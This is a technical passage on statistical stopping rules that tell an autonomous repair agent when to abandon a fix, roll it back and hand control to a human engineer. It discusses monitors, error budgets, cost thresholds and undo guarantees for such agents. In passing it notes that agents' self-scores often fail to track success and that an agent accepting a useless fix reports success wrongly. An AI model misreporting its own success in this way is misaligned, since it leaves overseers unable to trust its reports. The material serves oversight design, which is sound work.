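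Their own test gives later deaths more weight. It weights each death by 1 divided by the share of patients still alive just before it, and the weight stops growing after a time chosen in advance, here six months. If 60% of patients are alive at six months, each later death counts 1.67 times as much as one at the start. When the effect is delayed, this test needs 150 patients per group for 90% power, compared with 180 for the standard test. An agent could similarly give early probes less weight instead of discarding them.

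Magirr and Jiménez warn that another popular test with heavier weighting, which gives the earliest deaths almost no weight, can show a benefit when the treatment is no better than the alternative, or even worse. Their milder weights avoid this.

Cai and Pan treat the onset as unknown. They ask clinicians for the earliest and latest plausible onset, plus a typical value if possible, and turn the answers into a probability distribution. The trial's stopping rule then controls the false-positive rate averaged over that distribution, much like the two-lag test above. In their simulations, power fell steadily as the onset became later. An engineer could answer the same questions about a rollback or a cache refill, which would give the agent a usable lag model before it had any records.

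### Surrogate outcomes

When the final outcome takes too long to observe, researchers may use a *surrogate*, an earlier measurement that predicts it. *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker* (Parast and Bartroff, 2024) develops a test that can stop a trial early based on the surrogate alone. The test relies on an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome.

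Let μ(s) be the average final outcome among untreated patients in the earlier study whose surrogate value was s, with higher outcomes being better. The estimated effect in the new study is

(average of μ(s) over treated patients) − (average of μ(s) over untreated patients).

The calculation uses the untreated patients' relationship for both groups because separate relationships can carry over the effect found in the earlier study. If the surrogate were pure noise, for example, using separate relationships would reproduce that effect even if the new treatment did nothing.

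The method assumes that μ is the same in both studies. If it is, the true effect minus the estimate equals the average amount by which treated patients do better than untreated ones with the same surrogate value. The estimate therefore does not overstate the effect as long as this average is not negative.

A restart can violate that condition. Suppose an agent's records show that, among servers left alone, 95% of those at 40% memory use run for another week without an outage, compared with 40% of those at 90% memory use. A restart that lowers memory use from 90% to 40% would appear to raise the chance of a week without an outage by 55 percentage points. But if the server still has a leak, its memory will fill up again, and the true gain may be close to zero. The growth rate of memory use would be a better surrogate, because a restart that leaves the leak in place does not change it.

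### When late results keep an e-process valid

If results arrive late and out of order, an e-process remains valid only under certain conditions. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, prove a guarantee for a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and learns later whether the set missed the correct one. The service has a certified maximum miss rate b, and each result multiplies the evidence by

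1 + λ(M − b),

where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With failed probes as misses, b = 0.1 and λ = 4.44, the factors are 5 and 0.556, the same as in the running case.

The agent processes results in the order they arrive. The false-alarm limit still holds if

- the system stays the same throughout,
- the results are independent, each with a miss probability of at most b,
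- the delays are independent of the results, and
- the agent chooses λ before it sees each batch of results.

Under these conditions, delay slows detection but creates no extra false alarms. Dubey and Huo simulated seven patterns of delay, including fixed delays of up to 100 queries and random delays. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, the actual rates stayed between 1.9% and 2.2%. Each fixed delay postponed every alarm by exactly the length of the delay.

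The guarantee fails when the delay depends on the outcome. If failed probes report at once and successful ones take ten minutes, the agent sees only failures for the first ten minutes, and three of them raise the evidence to 125. A working fix produces at least three failures in ten probes 7% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is already seven times the 1% limit.

Failures probably arrive later than successes more often than the reverse, because many failed probes are requests that wait for a reply until they time out. If failures take ten minutes to report and successes arrive at once, the SPRT will accept a fix after six successes. A failed fix produces at least six successes in ten probes 38% of the time, whereas the test usually accepts 3.5% of failed fixes.

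The agent can prevent both errors by scoring probes in the order it sent them and waiting the full ten minutes before scoring each one. A probe with no result by then counts as a failure, and the operators should include these timeouts when they estimate the healthy failure rate. The delay before scoring is then the same whether a probe succeeds or fails.

Late feedback also matters when an agent tests many fixes and its operators want to limit the share of abandoned fixes that were working. The method in Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, counts each test's full false-alarm level toward a shared limit, which rises with the number of abandoned fixes. If an engineer later confirms that a fix had failed, the level for that test no longer counts.

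For example, with a 5% target and four abandoned fixes, the budget is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Forty tests at the 0.5% level use all of it. Confirming that all four abandoned fixes had failed frees enough of the budget for four more tests. If confirmation takes a week, the agent has to wait or use stricter tests, but its error guarantee still holds.

### Readings that overlap

A delay can also make successive results depend on each other. If a reading is taken every minute and averages the last ten minutes, consecutive readings share nine minutes of data. Similarly, two year-ahead inflation forecasts made a month apart have eleven months in common, so one surprise can make both wrong.

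*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) developed e-values for forecasts with a fixed delay. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies them to monthly forecasts up to a year ahead. For a delay of h readings, the method splits the data into h sub-streams. With h = 3, the first contains readings 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second 2, 5, 8, and the third 3, 6, 9. Readings within a sub-stream are far enough apart that each result is available before the next bet, so multiplying their factors is valid.

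The average of the sub-streams is valid evidence at a time chosen in advance, but it is not an e-process that the agent can check continuously. Each bet is fair given what was known h readings earlier. An agent that watches every sub-stream has newer information that may help predict a pending bet's outcome, so it could stop at a moment that makes a false alarm more likely.

Grob and colleagues describe a correction in which the agent records the highest value each sub-stream has reached, averages these maxima, and divides the average by e × ln h. It can then raise the alarm at 1/α as usual. For h = 10, the divisor is 6.26, so with a 1% limit the average has to reach 626 instead of 100.

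Dividing the data is the larger drawback. If probes up to ten minutes apart could depend on each other in unknown ways, each sub-stream would receive one probe every ten minutes. Detecting a failed fix would usually take more than an hour, compared with about ten minutes for independent probes. Where possible, operators should give the agent individual probe results instead of a moving average. If those results are independent but late, the agent doesn't need to split them.

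### Fixes that overlap

An agent may try a second fix before the first has had time to work. Suppose it restarts the service at minute 0, changes a setting at minute 5, and sees the probes recover at minute 10. The restart may have taken ten minutes to work, or the setting change may have taken five. If both lags are plausible, the two explanations predict the same probe results at every minute, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 and further probes can't tell them apart.

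The guarantee for late results does not apply here, because Dubey and Huo prove it only for a single unchanged system and explicitly exclude changes made in response to the data. Results from before and after a second fix are evidence about different systems.

A joint failure is easier to interpret than a joint success. If the service is still broken after both fixes' lags have passed, the combination has failed and the agent can abandon it, although one fix may have helped while the other did harm. If the service has recovered, the agent should record that both fixes preceded the recovery and not credit either one alone. If it is safe, the agent can later reverse one fix to see whether the fault returns.

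With enough servers, the agent can test both fixes at once by randomly assigning servers to four groups: neither fix, the restart only, the setting only, or both. It estimates the effect of the restart as the average of two differences in failure rate:

½ × [(neither − restart only) + (setting only − both)].

If the failure rate is 0.5 with neither fix, 0.1 with the restart alone, 0.5 with the setting alone and 0.1 with both, the restart lowers the failure rate by 0.4 and the setting has no effect. The agent still has to wait out the lag, but only once.

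If there are too few servers or the groups affect each other, the agent has to try one fix at a time. With a ten-minute hold-off, each failed attempt takes about 20 minutes to judge. In SREGym, the agent Stratus averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis when there was no noise. At that pace, those attempts would take about 75 minutes. During a serious outage, it may be better to apply two fixes together, even though the agent won't learn which one worked.

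Overlapping fixes can also postpone the handover indefinitely if each one starts a new hold-off. A single deadline counted from the first fix prevents this, just as an overall timeout limits retries.

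## Choosing a rule and setting its thresholds from costs

No rule in the three families is best at everything, so operators have to decide which errors they can tolerate. Their choice depends mostly on costs, how often the agent's fixes fail, and how many fixes it may try.

### The three families side by side

The table compares four rules in the running case. The timeout hands over after 12 minutes unless seven probes in a row have succeeded. The window rule abandons the fix if at least 6 of 18 probes fail. The SPRT uses the boundaries 95 and 0.0505, and CUSUM uses the threshold 9.32.

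| | Timeout | Window | SPRT | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fixes abandoned | 28% | 0.6% | 0.6% | at most 0.5% in an hour, 13% in a day |
| Failed fixes missed | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% | none, if left running |
| Mean minutes to abandon a failed fix | 12 | 12 | 9.7 | 18 to 21 |
| Working fixes abandoned if the effect takes 10 minutes | 96% | 56% | 68% | 18% in the first 10 minutes |
| Relapse after the fix is accepted | missed | missed | missed | found in 18 to 21 minutes |
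| Broken service fails only 30% of probes | misses 21% | misses 53% | misses 46% | takes about 70 minutes |
| Healthy service fails 20% of probes | abandons 58% | abandons 13% | abandons 12% | false alarm every 9 hours |

The SPRT is the best of the four rules for judging a new fix when its assumptions hold. But if the fix takes ten minutes to work, the timeout, the window and the SPRT all abandon most working fixes, so setting the hold-off correctly matters more than choosing among those three.

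CUSUM is weakest against a mild relapse. With these settings, its score rises on average only if the service fails more than about 27% of its probes. If failures rise from 10% to 20%, the score still drifts down and reaches the threshold only by chance, after about nine hours. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when agents can safely reuse remembered solutions, notes that most analyses of a CUSUM with wrong figures assume the score drifts upward after the change. Operators who care about mild relapses should therefore build the score for a lower failure rate.

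When the likelihood ratio is estimated, a threshold set from recorded runs is safer than one from e-process theory. In tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, the e-process threshold produced more false alarms than the limit allowed on both MATH and HotpotQA.

Improving the score can also shorten the delay more than improving the rule. Itkin compared detectors of made-up text at the same average run length. Replacing a simple score with a more flexible one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating that score with CUSUM instead of applying a plain threshold cut it by another 4.5.

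### Matching the rule to the outcome

The SPRT is the natural choice for detecting a fix that never works. If a fix is slow to take effect, the rule needs a hold-off period or a model of the lag. CUSUM is suited to detecting a relapse after a fix has worked. To catch a harmful fix, the agent should run a separate test for worse readings, starting in the first minute, and also check parts of the service that the fix was not meant to change.

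A timeout is still the better rule when the agent has no readings to test while it waits. For example, if a repair to a billing job shows its result only in the next morning's report, the agent can only set a time at which a person will look.

A timeout also works well for detecting a crashed machine when missing heartbeats are the only evidence. If a healthy machine loses 1% of its heartbeats and a crashed one sends none, each missing heartbeat multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of a crash by 100. The sequential test is then equivalent to counting missing heartbeats, which a timeout does more simply.

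When operators don't know how a new kind of fix behaves, a sequential test is hard to set up because it needs failure rates for working and failed fixes, or at least limits on those rates. The break-even timeout needs only the cost of a handover, and its total cost is never more than twice that of the best decision made in hindsight.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls fixed limits brittle. With a limit of 20 iterations, an agent abandons a task that needs 50, but uses all 20 on a task that should have taken 5. The guide suggests escalating if the verifier's score has not improved during the last 20% of the budget, or if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold. Both rules need a signal that tracks success, and agents' scores of their own work often don't track it, so a fixed deadline is worth keeping as a backstop.

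### The threshold as a ratio of costs

Let p be the probability that the fix has failed, given the evidence so far. If the agent continues with a failed fix, it causes an extra loss C, compared with handing over now. If it hands over a working fix, it causes a needless handover, which costs H. The agent should abandon the fix when

p × C > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H/(H + C).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same threshold for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. A person's threshold also shows how bad they think one error is compared with the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

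To apply this to the running case, the agent needs the share of fixes that fail, π. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of failure at the start, π/(1 − π), by the likelihood ratio. The agent therefore abandons the fix when

likelihood ratio > (H/C) × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose 30% of fixes fail, and a needless handover does as much harm as H = 30 minutes of outage. The agent reviews each fix every ten minutes, so continuing with a failed one adds C = 10 minutes of outage. The agent should then abandon the fix when the probability of failure exceeds 30/40, or 75%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3 × 7/3 = 7. One failed probe gives a ratio of 5, so the agent continues, but a second in a row raises it to 25 and the agent hands over. With three failures in ten probes, the probability of failure is only 47%, so the agent continues.

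Now suppose the service handles payments and each minute of outage does ten times as much harm, while a needless handover does no more harm than before. C rises to 100, the threshold falls to 23%, and the required likelihood ratio falls to 0.7. The ratio starts at 1, which is already above 0.7, so the agent should hand over before running any probes. One successful probe would lower the probability of failure to 19%, which is below the threshold and would justify continuing.

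On the log scale, the tenfold change moves the threshold by only 2.3, or about one and a half failed probes. Operators therefore don't need precise costs, but they need to know roughly which side of the starting point the threshold is on. By the same formula, the SPRT's upper boundary of 95, which comes from a conventional error limit, is right at a 30% failure rate only if a needless handover costs about 41 times as much as continuing with a failed fix until the next review.

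Some operators might instead choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested this with data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was a risk of 0.306. As the threshold implied by a doctor's or patient's own costs moved away from 0.306, using 0.306 soon became worse than treating everyone or no one.

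### Estimating the costs

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns that people can write down sets of costs that make no economic sense. This often happens when they measure different outcomes from different starting points. If the fix has failed, an engineer will have to repair the service whether the agent hands over now or later, so the repair time should not count against handing over now. If the operators include it there, they must also include it in the cost of continuing.

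*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes how costs were estimated for one content-moderation system. The cost of a review was the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate. The cost of an undetected error was the expected revenue lost from customers who would leave because of it. A web service's operators could make similar estimates from engineers' time and lost sales.

The cost of a handover also depends on what else the engineer is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents whose questions compete for one person's attention. If three agents call the same engineer at once, a needless handover from one delays the response to the other two, so H should rise with the number of open requests.

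Operators who count failures but ignore the losses from handing over control will set the threshold for handover too low. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated an AI system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. A monitor that detected the change and switched to a fallback cut the average number of failures from 219.9 to 40.6. But when each task handled by the fallback counted as 0.20 of a failure, the total loss was 9.5 higher than without the switch. Switching reduced the total loss only if each fallback task counted as less than 0.19 of a failure, the amount by which the fallback lowered the failure rate.

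Letting the agent weigh these costs by intuition is also risky. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that case. The model then made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

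These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would have escalated most decisions even at perfect accuracy. By the researchers' formula, a 53% threshold is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and a 92% threshold is right if it costs about 12 times as much. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

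When the prompt stated that an error cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved unless it also reasoned at length. After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, Qwen made almost no errors, but only about 84% of its choices were correct when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. A short program can do this arithmetic without training, so the difficult part for an agent is estimating the probability of failure.

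### The value of another probe

The cost formula compares handing over now with continuing until the next review. It leaves out a third choice, waiting for another probe before deciding.

In the payments example, an immediate handover has an expected cost of 0.7 × 30 = 21. If the agent instead watches two probes, hands over at the first failure, and continues until the next review only if both succeed, the expected cost falls to about 16. Each minute of waiting on a failed fix costs 10, but the agent avoids many needless handovers. The formula therefore gave the wrong result, an immediate handover, even though the costs and probabilities were right.

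Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the best rule for when a small language model should hand its task to a larger one. In the main simulation, the small model would succeed on 60% of tasks and the larger one on 90%. A simpler rule, which compared handing over now with finishing the task, handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and 68% overall, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The best rule also counted the value of further evidence. It handed over only 40% of tasks, reached 96.0% accuracy and used less computing.

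Waiting carried a small penalty in that simulation, 0.002 per step against 0.15 for a handover. When Shaikh made the waiting penalty ten times as large, the best rule at each of the first 20 steps was to hand over immediately. An agent should therefore wait for more evidence when probes are frequent and the outage is mild, but not when each minute of delay does great harm.

Shaikh also tested what happens when the probabilities are wrong, by making some failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones. With 30% of the failing tasks disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks the model handed over fell from 47% to 37%. No threshold can correct this, because the disguised failures look like successes. These results come from simulations with known probabilities, and Shaikh's first test on real coding models did not include the best rule.

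### How many handovers are justified

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly needless handovers if few fixes fail. If a share π of fixes fail, the rule catches a share d of those failures, and it abandons a share f of working fixes, then

share of handovers that are justified = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 30% of fixes fail and the rule catches 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%, then 0.285/(0.285 + 0.007), or about 98%, of handovers are justified. The table shows how this percentage changes for an agent whose fixes rarely fail.

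| Fixes that fail | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 80% |
| 5% | 83% | 33% |

Improving the agent can thus make its alarms less credible. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, an engineer on call for the better agent would find nothing wrong in two out of three alarms, and might start to ignore them. The cost formula accounts for this by raising the required likelihood ratio as π falls. If π drops from 30% to 5%, the threshold of 7 in the first example rises to 57. Operators should therefore update the threshold as the agent's record changes.

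### One error budget for the whole episode

An agent that tries several fixes has several chances to make a mistake. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per opportunity, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent opportunities is 40%. If the opportunities depend on each other in unknown ways, the only safe upper limit is the sum of the individual rates, here 50%.

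Repeated attempts also increase the chance of accepting a useless fix. With the SPRT, an agent that tries four useless fixes in a row will accept one of them about 13% of the time. When it does, it will report a success and stop looking for the fault.

The solution is to set a single error limit for the whole episode and divide it among the attempts. Dubey and Huo require every attempt, including discarded ones, to use part of the limit, because otherwise the system could keep trying until it got a favourable result by chance. The division works even if the attempts depend on each other. Here are three ways to divide a 1% limit.

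| Attempt | Equal shares, at most four attempts | Shares in proportion to 1/r, at most four attempts | Shares of 6/(π²r²), no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.61% |
| r = 2 | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| r = 3 | 0.25% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| r = 4 | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.04% |

In the last column's formula, π is the number 3.14. Dubey and Huo describe the first and last methods. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) discusses the middle one and notes that it needs a maximum number of retries set in advance. Most operators will want to cap retries anyway, and the middle method favours early attempts, which the agent uses most often.

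Smaller shares make the later tests slower. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that later tests may need more data or end without a result. For an e-process in the running case, the added delay is small. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.25% raises the threshold from 100 to 400, so detecting a failed fix takes about three more probes.

A test with a fixed amount of data degrades much more. deVadoss simulated an AI system that must pass an audit of 400 trials each time it returns to service, up to 24 times, with an overall error limit of 5%. The audit should approve a system only if its failure rate is below 5%. The table gives the results when unacceptable systems failed exactly 5% of the time.

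| Method | Acceptable systems approved | Chance of at least one wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the limit at each audit | 21% | 1% |
| Use the full 5% at each audit | 94% | 23% |
| Earn back part of the limit with each approval | 92% | 34% |

With halving, the audit approved almost nothing after the fifteenth return. The last method, *alpha-investing*, allows some wrong approvals but limits, roughly, their share of all approvals. That share was 2.7% in this simulation.

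It makes more sense for operators to set an error limit for each incident and track the expected total than to share one limit among all the incidents in an agent's lifetime. With a shared limit, later tests would eventually become too strict for the agent to abandon any fix. An agent with one incident a day, a 70% success rate and a 1% false-alarm limit per incident would hand over needlessly at most about 2.6 times a year.

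### A combined rule

No single rule covers a slow start, a failure and a later relapse, but an agent can run different rules in turn. If a working fix takes at most ten minutes to have an effect, for example, the agent could proceed as follows.

1. For the first ten minutes, it ignores signs of ordinary failure but runs the earlier test for harm, and hands over if the evidence reaches 100.
2. From minute 10, it runs the SPRT with boundaries of 100 and 0.05. At minute 40, after 30 probes, it hands over if the test is still undecided.
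3. If it accepts the fix, it runs CUSUM for a day with a threshold of ln 144,000, or about 11.9.

The probability of abandoning a working fix is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate stages.

| Stage | Chance of abandoning a working fix |
|---|---|
| Harm test, first 10 minutes | 0.4% |
| SPRT with deadline, minutes 10 to 40 | 1.3% |
| CUSUM, the following 24 hours | at most 1% |
| Total | at most 2.7% |

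The first figure is the chance that a fix that has not yet taken effect fails its first eight probes, 0.5⁸, because no other sequence of results can trigger the harm test within ten minutes. The second is the rate given earlier for the SPRT with a limit of 30 probes, and the third is the earlier bound for CUSUM over one day, 1,440/144,000.

This use of CUSUM limits the false-alarm probability over a set period instead of the average run length. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) recommends setting thresholds from that probability when monitoring has a fixed end, and from the average run length when it has none. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) considers the limit on probability the most important one in practice, especially where security is at stake. To watch each fix for a week with the same 1% limit, the operators would multiply 144,000 by seven,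 which would delay the detection of a relapse by about four minutes.

If the SPRT accepts a failed fix, CUSUM will usually detect the failure about 23 minutes later, so the handover is delayed rather than missed. If 30% of fixes fail and the agent eventually catches nearly all of them, about 94% of its handovers will be justified.

The 2.7% limit holds only if probes are independent, the healthy failure rate is at most 10%, and every working fix takes effect within ten minutes. If 2% of working fixes take longer, the limit rises to 4.7%. If the agent may try a second fix, the first two stages happen twice and the limit rises from 2.7% to 4.4%, provided the final deadline moves to minute 80 so that both fixes get their full time.

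The agent can also respond in steps before it hands over control. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting the system's actions when a signal first crosses a threshold, switching to a conservative policy if the problem persists, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. It recommends choosing these thresholds by weighing missed failures, false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload. In the combined rule, the agent could stop making changes once the likelihood ratio reaches 7, the cost threshold from the first example, and call the engineer only when it reaches 100.

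### When errors cluster and each switch has a cost

The rules so far assume that a handover happens only once and that an agent's past errors don't affect its chance of making another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, control can pass back and forth between an autonomous agent and a human who works with AI assistance, and each error temporarily makes further errors more likely.

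They distinguish errors about the state of the project, such as a false claim that a setting is missing, from errors of action, such as opening a file at the wrong path. The rate of each type of error at time t is

rate(t) = baseline + sum of the effects of past errors,

where each effect fades with time. Statisticians call this a *Hawkes process*, and they also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. An error of one type can raise the rate of the other as well as its own.

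Yan and colleagues tested whether error history improves predictions on two sets of agent records. AgentLogs contains 163 coding sessions. They fitted their models to 85 of these and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs in which agents had to balance competing goals, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. For each set, they compared a model that included past errors with one that used only the context, such as the repository or scenario, and measured the gain in log likelihood on records the models had not seen.

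| Prediction | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, when errors occur | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, when they occur and of which type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails, per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are positive but uncertain. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because the error labels in AgentLogs are provisional and they enlarged its test set after looking at earlier results. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks may be harder than the context variables show, which would make errors cluster even if none influenced another.

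When setting a threshold, how much recent errors raise the chance that the next fix will fail matters more than why they raise it. If they raise it from 30% to 50%, the required likelihood ratio in the first cost example falls from 7 to 3, and one failed probe is enough to justify a handover.

The second part of the paper covers when control should switch between the agent and the human. The controller chooses how urgently to switch and, while the human is in charge, how much effort to spend on checking. The model penalizes operation, checking, instability in the project and each switch. Greater urgency makes a switch happen sooner on average, but the timing is still random, so the researchers note that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

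Yan and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulation. The controller received a fading memory of past errors but not the true error rates. The table gives its average score for each starting arrangement, where higher (less negative) scores are better. The benchmark is an approximate best solution that uses the true rates.

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
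|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with memory of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The controller with a memory of errors came close to the benchmark. When the human started in control, the controller without this memory did worse than never switching. But the memory did not help two other learning algorithms, so its benefit may depend on the training method.

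The best division of control depended heavily on the assumed error clustering and costs. When the agent started in control, the human's share of the time rose from 0.9% when errors clustered at half the normal strength to 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut that share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher cost per switch made the controller more likely to leave control with whoever had it at the start. An operator copying such a policy would therefore have to measure, from the agent's own records, how strongly its errors cluster.

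The simulation assumes that human checking weakens the clustering. It also assumes that the controller sees each error as it happens, which is rarely true of a failed fix. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that if detection is delayed, errors could accumulate before the human takes over, and longer periods of supervision might then be worthwhile. They leave that case to future work, so the model does not yet show how an agent should share control when its errors are detected ten minutes late.

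## Undoing the action and handing over to a human

Once a rule triggers and the agent abandons its fix, the agent must stop acting, undo its changes or hold the system in a safe state, notify a person, pass on the evidence, and wait until that person accepts control. These steps can overlap. An undo may take seconds while an engineer takes minutes to respond, so the agent should usually send the notification first.

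In the running example, the agent can't undo its fix, because no command reverses a restart. It can only stop making changes and wait. It could undo other fixes, such as a changed setting, by restoring the earlier state.

### Stratus and its no-regression rule

Stratus, the repair agent from the SREGym tests, has a fixed procedure for undoing its work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, borrow the idea of a *transaction* from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. Each repair attempt is one transaction:

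1. Stratus records the state of the system as a checkpoint.
2. It runs at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity of the fault and compares it with the severity at the checkpoint.
4. If severity has not risen, it commits the changes, which means that it keeps them. Otherwise it undoes them all.

Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe.

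If severity is b when Stratus starts, the rule guarantees that it is at most b after every transaction. The proof is that no single transaction can raise severity, because Stratus either commits with severity no higher than at the checkpoint or undoes its changes, which returns the system to the checkpoint.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that only one agent at a time can change the system. Stratus enforces this with a lock on its own agents, but an engineer or another program could still make changes. The second is that an undo restores the checkpoint exactly. Stratus records each change and the component's earlier state, then reverses the changes starting with the latest. It refuses or replaces commands it can't reverse, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when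 a change affects an application's own data or anything outside the system.

The proof also assumes the fault doesn't change over time, but a growing memory leak can push severity above b while Stratus is only reading logs. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30 before Stratus undoes the change. Users would have experienced the higher severity, even though the recorded severity is 15 both before and after the transaction.

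Undoing failed attempts made a large difference on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, now an old model, Stratus solved 9 of 13 repair problems. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing the previous attempt, and 2 when it could not retry. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system harder to fix. But on ITBench, Stratus solved half of the 18 problems with or without undo, mostly by restarting components.

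### When one severity reading misleads

Stratus decides whether to commit by comparing two measurements, either of which can be wrong. Suppose severity in the running case is the number of failed probes, and each probe failed with probability 0.5 before the fix. The agent uses the same number of probes before and after the fix, and undoes the fix if more of them fail afterward. The table shows how often it undoes the fix.

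| Failure rate when the agent measures again | Undone, 1 probe each time | Undone, 10 probes each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the fix works) | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 (no effect, or none yet) | 25% | 41% |
| 0.9 (the fix does harm) | 45% | 97% |

Ten probes are enough to tell a working fix from a very harmful one, but only after the fix has taken effect. Before then, the agent undoes 41% of fixes and commits the other 59%, whether they are good or bad. Extra probes make the agent more likely to undo a slow fix, because the rule commits after a tie, and ties are common with a single probe but rarer with more.

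Because of regression to the mean, the rule is also more likely to commit a harmful fix if the failure count before the fix was high by chance. If the fix raises the failure rate to 0.6, the rule commits it 83% of the time when the agent counted seven failures in ten beforehand, compared with 37% when it counted a more typical five.

Unrelated disturbances, like the noise in SREGym, can make a bad fix look good. They can also lead the agent to undo a good fix if they begin just after it is applied.

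Stratus reduces one source of error by declaring a repair complete only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and the components are healthy. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. All its components appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests returned errors, so Stratus kept working and found the cause.

A safer design would keep the checkpoint until the combined rule described earlier has accepted the fix. But the longer the agent waits, the more likely someone else is to have changed the same component, and restoring the old state would then erase that person's work.

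### Estimating whether an undo will work

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, a system that considers the undo before it acts. A language model proposes repairs, and GuardedAct tries each one on a simplified copy of the service. From this simulation it calculates a *blast radius*, B, which is larger when the repair degrades more of the surrounding services, for longer, or when those services carry more traffic. It then calculates

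rollback confidence = 1 − (B / largest B among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r),

where r is a score for how easily engineers can reverse that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set r from 30 past recoveries. It is 0.90 for restoring an old configuration, 0.30 for redirecting traffic and only 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out a repair by itself if the confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a human.

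Under this formula, GuardedAct can always restore a configuration without approval because the confidence never falls below 0.9. It can restart a service without approval only if the restart's blast radius is at most 44% of the largest among the proposals. A harmless restart therefore needs approval if it is the only proposal, and a damaging one can proceed without approval if another proposal is much worse. An absolute limit on the blast radius would avoid this.

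Cai and colleagues injected five types of fault into a test application, 100 times each. They compared GuardedAct with a language model that acted directly, a fixed set of rules, and a model restricted to the same five types of repair but without the simulation.

| | Direct model | Fixed rules | Restricted model | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
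| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful undo after a failed repair | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

One undo in ten failed even in the best case here, so Stratus's assumption that an undo restores the system exactly is optimistic. The agent should check the system after an undo, as it would after a fix.

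GuardedAct's safety also relies on frequent human help, since it sent 35% of its actions to a human. Its average recovery time was still only 61.4 seconds, which probably leaves out the wait for an engineer. Recovery required only three healthy checks in a row, ten seconds apart, which is too short to detect most relapses.

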